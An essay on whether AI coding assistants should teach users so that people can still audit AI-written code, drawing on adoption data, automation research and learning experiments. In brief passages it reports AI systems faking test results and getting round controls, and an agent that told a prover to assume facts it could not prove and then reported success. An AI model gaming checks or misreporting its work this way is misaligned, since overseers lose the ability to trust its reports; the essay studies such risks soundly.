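# Should AI coding assistants teach, so that people can still check the code?

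## What it means to deliver, teach and audit code

An AI coding assistant, such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code, uses a language model to help people write software. A user can describe in ordinary English what a program should do and get working code in seconds. Delivering means providing that code, whether or not the user understands it. The same assistant could also teach, by explaining the code, offering a hint or leaving part of the work to the user, so that the user becomes better able to understand or write code.

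By default, assistants mostly deliver code. Whether they should teach more often matters outside the classroom too, because somebody has to be able to tell whether AI-written code does what it should and, if not, why it fails. That person is an auditor, whatever their job title. The auditor is often the user who asked for the code, and sometimes a colleague who has never seen it before.

### How much code AI writes, and who looks at it

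Coding assistants come in three forms. Completion, the oldest, proposes the next line or block as the user types, and the user accepts it with a keystroke. In chat, the user asks for code or an explanation in a panel beside the editor, then copies or applies whatever looks useful. A coding agent takes an instruction, plans the work, edits the files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail, so the user mainly instructs and reviews. The agent often submits its work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes to a shared codebase that somebody is supposed to check before merging.

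Coding assistants differ in how much thought they require from users. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) watched developers use a chat assistant, and some spent several minutes composing a single question. They suspect that users would learn less with completion tools and agents, which skip that step. This is a reasonable guess, but they tested only chat.

Coding agents are spreading quickly. They opened 110 million pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2026, more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March (Rojas, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, 2026). A 2026 survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, found that 90% of developers use agents weekly and put the AI-generated share of code at 47% (Cross, *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, 2026). Google's chief executive said in April that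 AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approved it. At Anthropic, Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code's code (InfoQ, *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code*, 2026).

These percentages don't measure the same thing. A pull request can change one line or ten thousand. Developers' figures for their own work are estimates, and may include code that AI merely helped with. In a survey by the code-checking company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals put the share of code that AI "generated or significantly assisted" in 2025 at 42% on average. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. A fair estimate for late 2026 is around half of new code, and well above that at the AI companies.

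Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some components of AI research and development while humans remain involved. "Involved" could describe a programmer who rewrites half of a change or one who types a single correction.

The evidence on how well people understand the code they approve is less reassuring. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, described a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. 47% said their organizations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the bottleneck figure deserves some suspicion, but it agrees with much better data. Chen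 and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The Claude Code team has gone furthest in accepting incomplete understanding, and says that nobody there keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

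### One request, five kinds of help

Suppose a user is building a course-registration page and asks for a function that enrols a student in a course over a slow network. A good answer in JavaScript, the language of web pages, might look like this:

```javascript
async function enrollCourse(student, course) {
  showInSchedule(course);
  try {
    await saveEnrolment(student, course);
  } catch (error) {
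    removeFromSchedule(course);
  }
}
```

The function first shows the course in the student's schedule, so that the page doesn't seem frozen, and then sends the enrolment to the server. If the server rejects it or doesn't respond in time, `saveEnrolment` raises an error and the function removes the course from the schedule.

All of this depends on the word `await`. JavaScript doesn't stop while a request travels over the network. The call to `saveEnrolment` immediately returns a "promise", a placeholder for an answer that hasn't come yet, and `await` makes the function wait for that answer. Without `await`, the function finishes before the answer comes. If the request fails ten seconds later, the `catch` block can't handle the error because the function has already ended. The course stays on the screen even though the server has no record of it, and it disappears when the student reloads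 the page.

Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, calls this a "ghost course" and, in an experiment, planted a somewhat cruder version of the fault in novices' programs. The fault is small, and an automatic checker or a second AI model would often catch it. It is a useful example because it involves only one word, the code around it looks right, and the page works as long as the server accepts the request.

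An assistant that only delivers code returns the eight lines and stops. An agent would also put them in the right file, run the tests and report that enrolment works. If the `await` is missing, the user still sees much the same reply and, on a fast connection, much the same page.

Delivering code with an explanation adds a paragraph on why the function waits and what happens if the server refuses the request. The user doesn't have to read it. The explanation can also mislead. An assistant that has left out the `await` may still say that the code waits for the server, and a user who reads only the explanation will believe it.

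An explanation gate makes the explaining compulsory and turns it round. The assistant writes the code, but the user can't apply it before explaining it adequately. Sankaranarayanan built one as an add-on to the Cursor editor, and it works in steps:

1. The add-on watches for insertions of at least two lines, or at least 50 characters, and treats them as probably AI-written.
2. It blocks the change and asks the user to explain the code's causal logic, including how it handles updates to the page's data.
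3. A second language model, from a different company than the one that wrote the code, grades the explanation from 1 to 5.
4. A grade of 3 or more unlocks the change. Below that, the user gets two or three guiding questions that don't give the answer away, and tries again.

The grades follow the SOLO taxonomy, a scale from education research that ranks answers by how well they connect ideas. A user who writes that clicking the button adds the course gets a 1. A user who names the function and says that it sends data to the server and then changes the page gets a 2. To pass, the user must explain cause and effect, for instance that `await` delays the update until the server has confirmed, which keeps the page and the server consistent. For a 5, the user must also cover awkward cases, such as undoing the change when the request fails. Passing the gate therefore requires exactly the knowledge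 that a person would need to notice the missing word.

Scaffolding means giving the user partial help and reducing it over time. The assistant might return the function with the fourth and sixth lines blank and, as a hint, ask what the student should see during a request that could take ten seconds, and what they should see if it then fails. Next time it might give only the function's name and the hint, and the time after that nothing until the user asks. If the help never shrinks, the user remains as dependent on it as they were at the start.

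Finally, the assistant can withhold the function, although it could write it. It might instead ask what the user has tried, or point to the documentation on asynchronous code (code that carries on while it waits for something). Human tutors withhold answers to make pupils think. This leaves nearly all the work to the user, who may not solve the problem.

These categories overlap in practice. A user can ask an assistant that delivers code to explain why the `await` is there, and some products have learning modes that change the default.

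### What an auditor has to be able to do

Shen and Tamkin drew on research into how computer science courses test students. They distinguished four abilities and related them to overseeing AI-written code.

Debugging means identifying an error and diagnosing its cause. An auditor who hears that courses disappear after a reload has to trace that complaint to one missing word, ruling out other possible causes such as the button, the schedule display and the database. Code reading means working out what code does from its text. An auditor could use it to find the fault before it affects any student, by tracing the function and seeing that the `catch` block can never catch a failure. Conceptual knowledge means understanding the underlying principles, such as what a promise is and why showing a course before the server has confirmed it is acceptable only if there is a way to undo it. Without that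 knowledge, an auditor could read all eight lines carefully and still miss the fault.

The fourth ability, code writing, matters less for auditing, at least at the level of syntax. Somebody who can't remember whether `catch` takes brackets can ask an assistant. Shen and Tamkin therefore left code-writing questions out of their test, so that syntax errors wouldn't distort the scores. Anthropic, where the research took place, likewise expects remembering syntax to become less important and high-level system design to remain important.

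Faults in working programs are often less clear-cut than a missing word. In *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), a developer at the consultancy Thoughtworks with more than 20 years' experience listed occasions when an agent needed correcting. When a build ran out of memory, the agent raised the memory limit without asking why the build needed so much. Another time, it wrote a new interface component when the codebase already had one. Code like this runs and passes its tests, but it causes trouble weeks or months later, when somebody has to change it. The developer found that long experience mattered most for catching these slow faults, whereas catching misunderstood requirements took only attention. The agents of March 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the list is little evidence of how often such faults happen now. It is still a good guide to what auditing involves,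 including a lot of judgement about design that people wouldn't practise by hunting for bugs.

### Four results that are easy to confuse

Claims that AI makes programmers better or worse usually rest on one of four measurements.

| What a study measures | How | In the enrolment example |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted performance | Score the work that a person and the tool produce together | Does the finished page enrol students correctly? |
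| Comprehension of one's own code | Take the tool away and ask about the program the person has just made | Can the user say what happens on this page if the server refuses? |
| Transferable skill | Give an unassisted test on other code | Can the user handle a slow request in a payment form? |
| Success at finding faults | Supply code with known faults and count the catches | Does the user notice the missing `await`? |

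A person can do well on one of these and badly on another. Someone can perform excellently with an assistant and understand none of the code, since the assistant may have done everything. Someone may know one program thoroughly after working on it for years and still not understand another. Finding faults takes skill, time and the suspicion that something might be wrong, and a skilled reviewer with forty pull requests waiting may have neither the time nor the suspicion.

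Studies tend to fit more than one row. Shen and Tamkin's test comes closest to measuring transferable skill. Participants answered 14 questions, without AI, on seven concepts from a programming library they had just used for the first time. The test doesn't measure what they would remember a month later. Sankaranarayanan scored assisted performance with twelve automatic checks on a finished program, then had participants repair a fault in that program without AI. The repair draws on comprehension, but a strong debugger could fix a fault in unfamiliar code, so success doesn't prove that the participant understood the program beforehand.

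Sankaranarayanan also combines the two results into one number for what the paper calls epistemic debt, the gap between what a user's software does and what the user grasps:

epistemic debt = functional utility − corrective competence

The first term is a group's average score on the twelve checks, and the second is the percentage of the group who managed the repair. Subtracting a share of people from a share of points gives a figure with no clear unit, and that figure would change if the planted fault were easier or harder. The two results are more informative when reported separately.

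Developers' opinions of a tool are an even less direct measure of what they learn. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commit*, surveyed 2,989 developers at the bank BNY Mellon. Of these, 86% were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, yet around 60% thought it saved them less than an hour a week, and the two answers correlated only weakly (r = 0.34). Satisfaction is a poor guide even to the time developers believe they save, so it is unlikely to be a good guide to what they have learned. In interviews, developers at the bank also described technical expertise and ownership of their work as parts of productivity, and a count of finished tasks would miss both.

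Skill formation means acquiring a new ability, and deskilling means losing one through lack of practice. A beginner who has always accepted finished code may never learn what `await` does. A veteran who knew it well may, after two years of approving agents' pull requests, no longer notice when it is missing. Both would give the same wrong answer on a single test, so a study of deskilling has to measure the same people's skill before and after a long period of AI use, whereas a study of skill formation can compare beginners who learn with and without the tool. The beginner may need only an explanation, but the veteran has already heard it and needs practice, which an assistant can provide only by leaving some of the work to the veteran.

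## The argument that human oversight needs people who understand code

The case for coding assistants that teach rests on six premises, and different evidence bears on each.

1. People must be able to audit AI-written code. This is partly a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and partly a factual matter of which faults get past AI reviewers, tests and proofs.
2. Auditing takes skill. Experimenters can check this by planting faults in code and comparing who finds them.
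3. People build that skill, and keep it, by doing the work themselves. The evidence comes from learning experiments that end in an unassisted test, and from studies that follow the same people for months or years, in programming or in older professions such as aviation.
4. Assistants that deliver code take that work away. Usage logs and screen recordings show how much of the thinking users still do.
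5. Assistants that teach would give back enough of the work, at an acceptable cost. Testing this takes randomized comparisons of teaching with delivering that record both what people learn and how long they take.
6. Nothing cheaper would serve. This calls for comparisons with the alternatives, such as training courses, regular practice without AI, better automatic checks or a few specialist auditors.

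If all six premises are true, assistants should teach more than they do. Writers on automation have mostly defended the first four, which support only the conclusion that somebody should keep people skilled. An employer or a university could do that. The argument needs the last two premises to show that assistants should do it.

Auditing can take less skill than it seems to, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which concerns university mathematics, finds this true where a short, definite check exists, but says that verifying takes full competence where there is none, as with an unfamiliar argument. Programming involves both situations. Anybody can check that a course appears in the schedule after a click, but noticing a missing `await` takes an understanding of asynchronous code.

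An auditor can also lose some skills without much harm. In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026), a software engineer with more than a decade of experience, describes giving up on a simple coding test. Malouf could have taught the solution but couldn't write it in Java. This is deskilling, but the lost skill was writing code, which an auditor needs least.

### From control rooms to coding assistants

The idea is much older than AI coding tools. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants where computers handled routine control. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that automation made both jobs harder.

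Taking over from an automated system requires practice that operators no longer get. Knowledge of how a plant behaves develops only through use and feedback, so people won't understand or remember much of it from classes without practical exercises. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge feared that plants at the time were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations couldn't be expected to have.

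Even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a reviewer can approve a pull request without taking in the code. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator. The most successful automated systems might require the greatest investment in training, because operators rarely need to step in.

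A code reviewer can usually spend an hour on a change, run the program again and undo a mistake, whereas a plant operator may have only minutes. Bainbridge's points about timing and manual control therefore apply poorly to code review, but those about knowledge apply well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* re-examined three fields that depend on technology and found that the old ironies remained, along with new ones in cloud computing.

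The phrase "paradox of supervision" comes from *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), for which the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. The paradox is that using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that heavy use may wear away. One employee worried less about losing the skills themselves than about no longer being able to use AI safely on important work. A senior engineer could tell what a right answer should look like, and credited years of programming "the hard way". Bainbridge thought later generations would lack this kind of experience.

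Some of their colleagues weren't worried. One admitted to losing skills but expected to recover them if needed, and another doubted that programming would go back to how it was. The study recorded opinions and didn't test anybody's ability. The respondents worked for the company that makes the tool, and their answers weren't anonymous.

Shen and Tamkin tested the worry in an experiment and found that programmers who used AI learned less. Their starting point was that junior programmers, who gain the most speed from AI, are also the people who should be learning fastest. Human checks make high-stakes software safer only if the people doing them can understand code and find errors, and Shen and Tamkin expected weak understanding to matter more as AI systems became more capable. They were most concerned about safety-critical work, so their argument is narrower than one for teaching everybody.

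By July 2026 the argument had reached general policy writing. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* applies it to all kinds of professional work and to laws such as the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. By the paper's test, an overseer must still be able to do the job without AI. This seems too strict for code, since Malouf would fail the test but might still be a good auditor.

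### Leaving the review to another model

An AI reviewer can read every line of every change without losing focus after half an hour, and it gets better with each new model. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. Some very good engineers had missed all of them. If AI already finds bugs that such engineers miss, training more people to read code looks like a poor use of effort.

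That figure is good evidence that AI review adds something to human review, but not that AI could replace it, because the sample contains only bugs that people missed. It leaves out any bug that a person caught and Claude would have missed, since that bug never caused an incident. Claude would also have missed the other two thirds of the bugs in the sample, though today's models would probably do better.

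Human checking skill also matters when the automatic reviewer fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organization that decides how much human checking skill to pay for while an automated checker does much of the work. A better checker reduces the benefit of additional human skill, so the organization buys less of it. In the paper's simulation, replacing a weak checker with a strong one raised the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker was working. But when the checker stopped working, the organization that had used the strong one initially detected only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% for the organization that had used the weak one. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points after ten periods of retraining.

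These numbers come from a model with illustrative parameters, so their exact values mean little. Over a long run that includes the failures, the organization with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the other misses 15%. A company that cares about its average losses may therefore be right to let its people's skills decline. Keeping those skills makes sense where the losses from even one failure would be intolerable. In the simulation, requiring staff who could catch at least half of the errors during any failure added only about 15% to the organization's costs.

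An outage is easier to notice than a model that cheats, or than a blind spot that the reviewing model shares with the model that wrote the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects cases of AI systems faking test results, leaving work unfinished and getting round controls. To catch such problems, somebody has to be able to check the code without relying on the models.

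*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) argues that reviewing all AI-written code uses up the time that the agents saved, while reviewing none of it leaves regulated companies without evidence of oversight. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors sample important pieces of work at AI companies and question the people responsible, who must explain the work without AI help, as in a thesis defence. The team must thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, but doesn't have to explain why the resulting AI model acts as it does, since nobody in the industry can. If the team fails, work on that piece stops until it can show that it understands. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release.

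This makes the first premise more modest and more believable, because it requires only that people be able to audit the code that matters most and a sample of the rest. It also weakens the sixth premise. If an employer tests its staff on their own code, they have a reason to understand it and can learn however they like, so the assistant wouldn't have to teach anyone who didn't ask.

### Proof, and who checks what was proved

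A formal specification states precisely, in machine-readable form, what a program must guarantee. A prover is a tool that tries to show that the code meets the specification for every possible input. Tests cover only finitely many inputs, as *Intent Formalization* (2026) points out, and a person reading the code will think of only a few.

AI has greatly reduced the human effort needed to prove facts about code. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which agents wrote and verified security software, including encryption routines and a messaging client. The prover established 49,280 separate facts about the code, and the agents' human supervisor wrote no code or proofs. One encryption scheme took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for something comparable. If a machine can guarantee the code, learning to read it may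 soon seem as old-fashioned as learning to read a compiler's output.

However, the guarantee covers only what is in the specification, and somebody has to confirm that the specification captures what people wanted. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list, with a specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list passes the prover, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. In one part of the paper's test collection, all 182 examples with a mismatch between the request and the specification passed the prover.

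Philipp's project ran into this with a real protocol. An agent swapped two inputs in the formula for a connection's encryption keys. Every proof still passed because no specification covered the formula, and the error was found only when the first encrypted packet failed in a test against an independent program. It took a person to notice that another agent had told the prover to assume the facts the agent couldn't prove, and had then reported success.

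Models can do much of this checking too. In Amster and colleagues' tool, one model translates the specification into plain English without seeing the original request, so the request can't influence the translation. A second model then compares the translation with the request. The tool's accuracy, averaged over faithful and faulty specifications, was 88% to 93% depending on the formal language, compared with 80% to 84% for a single model shown both the request and the specification. It still accepted nearly 12% of the faulty specifications in Lean, one of the four languages. The models were small or middling by today's standards, so current ones should do better.

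People are bad at reading specifications. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether a robot team following a set of formal rules would always win a simple game of capture the flag. With three answers to choose from, they were right 45% of the time. They leaned towards approving the rules, and usually answered wrongly when the rules left the team a way to lose. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. A company that replaces code review with human approval of specifications may become less safe if it doesn't train people to do it.

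So proof greatly reduces how much code people have to read, and AI can compare a specification with a request. People still have to decide whether the request itself was right. They have to ask what would satisfy its wording and still be wrong, which is close to what someone good at debugging does.

### Auditing specifications and tests instead of code

Programmers once managed memory by hand, and most no longer know how. Some of Anthropic's engineers see English as the next step away from the machine. A test or a specification is usually shorter than the code and closer to what the user cares about, so it seems sensible to audit that instead. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) goes further and recommends that agents present whatever a person can most easily judge, which for a web page is the page itself.

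The comparison with earlier steps is imperfect because a compiler translates a program whose meaning the programming language defines, whereas an agent has to guess what an English sentence means. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same wrong assumption in both. In the enrolment example, every test will pass if the test server always accepts the request. A person who knows that servers sometimes refuse requests, and what the page should do then, will ask for a test of that case. That person needs to understand asynchronous code as well as someone who reads the function does, but doesn't need to know the syntax.

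Bad design can also get past tests. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), a participant recalled a project that had accumulated AI-written changes for months without enough people to review them. The team had to discard and rebuild a substantial feature once its architectural problems became visible. The study suggests that expertise may be shifting from inspecting lines of code to judgement about design, but leaves open how junior developers would acquire that judgement.

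The objection is largely right, but it mostly affects what an assistant should teach. Lessons on syntax would waste time. Hints about failure cases and questions about why the code is structured as it is would still help someone who never reads the code.

### A small corps of auditors

Airline passengers don't need to know how to fly, because a few trained people keep the skill and regulators make them practise. Gan and Gan describe the American rules: a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and an airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the preceding 90 days. Software could have an equivalent, perhaps a few thousand auditors with paid time to read and debug code without AI. Everyone else could accept delivered code. This would probably take far less of people's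 time than slowing down millions of users.

The obvious source of auditors is working programmers, and there will be fewer good candidates if beginners only ever receive finished code. The corps could train its own, but would have to start early. Gan and Gan illustrate this with an organization that loses 10% of its checking ability in each period, where new training first helps four periods after a crisis begins. To have an ability of 1 when it makes its fourth decision, the organization must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. Retraining people once the need arises would be too late to make up the difference.

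Outsiders also lack local knowledge. Bainbridge noted that operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Getting to know a large codebase takes much longer. An outsider can spot a missing `await`, but won't know that the team already has a component like the one an agent has just written. Bodkin and colleagues' auditors can get some of this knowledge by questioning the people responsible, if those people have it.

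A corps of auditors would therefore need apprentices, and each important project would need people inside it who understand its code. But the everyday assistant may not be the best way to train them. Gan and Gan cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. A course in which auditors practice finding planted faults might have a similar advantage, and it seems the most serious of the cheaper alternatives.

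### If models outgrow their auditors

Bainbridge also argued that if a company uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, it's unclear whose decision to accept when the two disagree, and she called the monitor's task impossible. The World Economic Forum's article shows how fast software development is approaching this situation. In 2023 the best AI system solved under 5% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test made from real faults in open-source code. Leading systems now solve well over 90% of a version that people have validated. By the time someone has spent years learning to audit code, it may be impossible for anyone to follow.

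Bodkin and colleagues expect AI to produce more output than humans can oversee long before that output becomes too difficult for them to understand. If they are right, there will be a period, perhaps a long one, when an expert can understand any given piece of code but can't read it all. Auditing a sample would be worthwhile during that time. So far, code hasn't become less readable as models have become more capable. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. They judged it partly by whether another engineer could understand it and build on it.

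Companies could also insist on readable code. Bainbridge pointed out that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a pace that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. A company that accepts this inefficiency may fall behind one that doesn't.

The argument for teaching may hold only for a limited time. If models come to write important programs that no expert can follow, teaching people to read code will not help, and oversight will depend on proofs and on other AI systems, though people would still have to decide what the software is for. This possibility favours teaching that is useful soon, such as helping engineers understand the systems they already run, over a long education in programming for its own sake.

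### Who needs to understand the code

The argument fails for the general public. A person who makes an app to track a football team needs it to work, but little harm follows if it doesn't. For applications that other people will rely on, *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends secure defaults and automatic checks before publication, because users who build entirely through conversation may be unable to review the code. These measures are surely more dependable than hoping that users will learn about security from an assistant's hints.

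The argument is strong for people in high-stakes roles. *Threat Landscape* reserves close human scrutiny for changes to authentication, cryptography, infrastructure and the pipelines that build and release software. Code in regulated industries and in AI companies' own research should get the same scrutiny. In these areas, a rare failure can do enough damage to justify paying for human skill that would look wasteful on average, and outside specialists can't review the code without insiders who know the system.

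Professional developers fall in between. Much of their work is easy to check or undo, so an assistant can write that code without teaching. But future auditors of high-stakes code will come from this group, and nobody knows which of this year's junior developers will be responsible for a payment system in five years. The defensible version of the argument is that assistants should teach people who audit high-stakes code or are preparing to, and should offer teaching to other professionals when it takes little extra time or effort. Even this version assumes that an assistant can teach these skills during ordinary work well enough to compete with a good training course.

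## Experiments outside programming on effort, worked examples and AI tutors

Psychologists have long compared people who work out an answer with people who are given one. Their experiments suggest that users learn little from code an assistant simply gives them, but that beginners may learn even less if the assistant withholds it. Recent trials of AI tutors test similar ideas in classrooms, mostly in mathematics and physics.

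### Producing an answer and reading one

The generation effect is people's tendency to remember what they have produced better than what they have read. Slamecka and Graf named it in *The Generation Effect* (1978). Their participants either read pairs of related words, such as "rapid" and "fast", or saw "rapid" with the letter "f" and completed the second word. Completing a word took little effort, but participants later remembered about 28% more of the words they had completed than of those they had read.

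Retrieval practice means recalling something from memory instead of looking at it again. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Roediger and Karpicke had students read a short passage about a scientific topic and then either reread it or write down whatever they could remember, without feedback. The rereaders recalled more of the passage after five minutes (81% against 75%) but less after a week (42% against 56%). In a second experiment, students who had only reread the passage were the most confident that they would remember it a week later, but they remembered the least.

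The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice slower and less accurate but improve later performance. Rohrer and Taylor's *The Shuffling of Mathematics Problems Improves Learning* (2007) gives an example. College students learned to calculate the volumes of four unusual solids. Some practised one kind of solid at a time, while others got the same problems in mixed order and had to work out which formula applied. During practice, the students with sorted problems got 89% right and those with mixed problems got 60%. On a test a week later, the sorted group scored 20% and the mixed group 63%.

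Smooth progress and learners' own sense of how well they did are therefore unreliable signs of learning. A same-day test can also mislead, which matters because most AI tutoring trials end with one.

In all three experiments, however, people already had what they needed to succeed. In one they knew the word "fast", in another they had read the passage, and in the third they had studied a tutorial on each solid. The experiments therefore don't show that people learn by trying to produce something they have never encountered.

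### When an example teaches more

Cognitive load theory, which John Sweller developed in the 1980s, starts from the fact that working memory can hold only a few new things at once. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) summarises the theory's three kinds of load. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself, extraneous load comes from how a teacher presents it, and germane load is the effort that builds lasting knowledge. Good teaching reduces extraneous load without reducing germane load.

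A beginner solving a problem unaided has to keep the goal, the current state and several possible next moves in mind. That leaves little capacity for noticing why a move worked, so they can reach the answer but learn almost nothing. A worked example shows each step of a solution, so the beginner doesn't have to search for the next move. Sweller and Cooper tested this with school students in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985). One group studied a worked example and then solved a similar problem, while the other group solved both. The example group spent an average of 32 seconds on the training material, compared with 186 for the other group. On later test problems, the example group was also faster, at 44 seconds against 78, and made half as many errors. But the advantage appeared only on problems with the same structure as the training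 problems.

The advantage of worked examples also disappears as people gain experience. Kalyuga and colleagues, in *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Worked Examples* (2001), taught trade apprentices to write small control programs for relay circuits. At first the apprentices learned more from worked examples, but after more training they learned more from solving problems. This change is called the expertise reversal effect. People who already have a method still have to read the example and match it to what they know, which takes effort and adds nothing. Tetzlaff and colleagues pooled 60 such experiments in *A Cornerstone of Adaptivity* (2025). People who knew little learned about 0.5 standard deviations (SD) more with a lot of help than with little, while people who knew a lot learned about 0.4 SD more with little help.

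An AI system can write useful worked examples. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with either worked solutions by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. People given ChatGPT's solutions improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those given no help. The difference in gains between ChatGPT's help and the tutors' help was not statistically significant.

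### What this predicts for withholding code

Someone who has never heard of a promise can't work out why the enrolment function has to wait for the server. An assistant that only asks what they have tried leaves them to trial and error. Cognitive load theory predicts that they would learn more from seeing the finished eight lines with an explanation and then immediately doing a similar task themselves, such as cancelling an enrolment. In the next function, the assistant could leave out the `await` and the `catch` block for them to fill in.

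For someone who has written dozens of these functions, the explanation is just more to read. They would gain more from doing the part that takes judgement, such as deciding what the page should show during a ten-second wait. There's little point in making them type out the rest, which is already easy for them.

So an assistant following this theory would show beginners the code and withhold more of it as they improve. This reverses a common intuition that beginners should struggle and experts have earned their shortcuts. Experience is also specific to a topic. A developer with twenty years of Java may be a beginner at asynchronous JavaScript, so an assistant couldn't choose the right kind of help from a job title.

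This doesn't justify assistants that simply deliver code. Sweller and Cooper's students had to solve a similar problem right after studying each example, which gave them a reason to study it. Someone who pastes in a function and moves on hasn't studied it as an example. The code may also come without any reasoning or contain a mistake.

Research on productive failure complicates the advice for beginners. In this method, learners attempt a problem that is too hard for them, usually fail, and then receive instruction. Sinha and Kapur combined 53 studies in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (2021) and found that students learned more this way than when instruction came first, by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. But the comparison was often with rather passive teaching. *DIY productive failure*, about a university biology course, notes that very few studies have compared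 the method with classes where students already practise and get feedback. If the result holds for code, it supports an assistant that briefly delays the solution to ask for an attempt, but not one that withholds the solution entirely.

### An AI tutor that gave answers and one that gave hints

In the best-known comparison of the two, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics in the autumn of 2023. They reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which appeared in *PNAS* in 2025. Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each one, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

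Only the practice period differed between groups. The comparison group had its textbooks and notes but no devices. Another group could chat with GPT-4, whose instructions were to help with the problem at hand ("GPT Base"). The last group used GPT-4 with much longer instructions ("GPT Tutor"), which included the correct solution, the mistakes that teachers expected, and a rule to give hints but never the full solution.

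Practice scores were 48% higher than the comparison group's with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the comparison group, which had never had AI. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the comparison group averaged 32%, so the loss was about 5 percentage points. GPT Tutor's hints prevented this loss, but students learned no more from them than from a textbook. The GPT Tutor group scored almost the same as the comparison group on the exam, and the margin of error rules out a gain of much more than 2 points.

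Copying seems to be the reason for the harm. GPT Base users' most common message was a request for the answer. When Bastani and colleagues sent that request ten times for each practice problem, GPT Base was right only 51% of the time. Its reasoning errors lowered students' practice scores but had no detectable effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. If students had studied the faulty solutions, they should have repeated the errors in the exam, so they seem to have copied the answers without taking them in. They also didn't notice the harm, since they thought they had learned as much as anyone else.

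Besides giving hints, GPT Tutor had been given the right answers, which GPT Base often lacked. A current model would rarely get school mathematics wrong, so the gap in practice scores would probably shrink or vanish. The harm might well remain, since wrong answers don't appear to have caused it and people are more tempted to copy from a reliable tool. So far, better models haven't clearly changed how much people learn. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many studies, finds no significant difference in learning between studies that used GPT-3.5 and those that used GPT-4.

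### AI tutors against classes and human tutors

Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, got a far more favourable result in an introductory physics course at Harvard. Their 194 students had one lesson in class and another at home with a tutor based on GPT-4, and half started at home. The class and AI versions used the same worksheet. The median test score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the AI lesson. The typical student spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with 60 in class. After adjusting for students' earlier results, the AI lesson's advantage was 0.63 SD. The true advantage was probably larger, because many students with the tutor scored near the top of the scale.

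The class was a strong comparison for the AI tutor, because students worked on problems in small groups with help from staff and then got feedback from the instructor. The tutor was instructed to reveal one step at a time and encourage students to make an attempt, but to give the answer to a student who demanded it. Like the tutor in the Turkish experiment, it had full solutions to work from.

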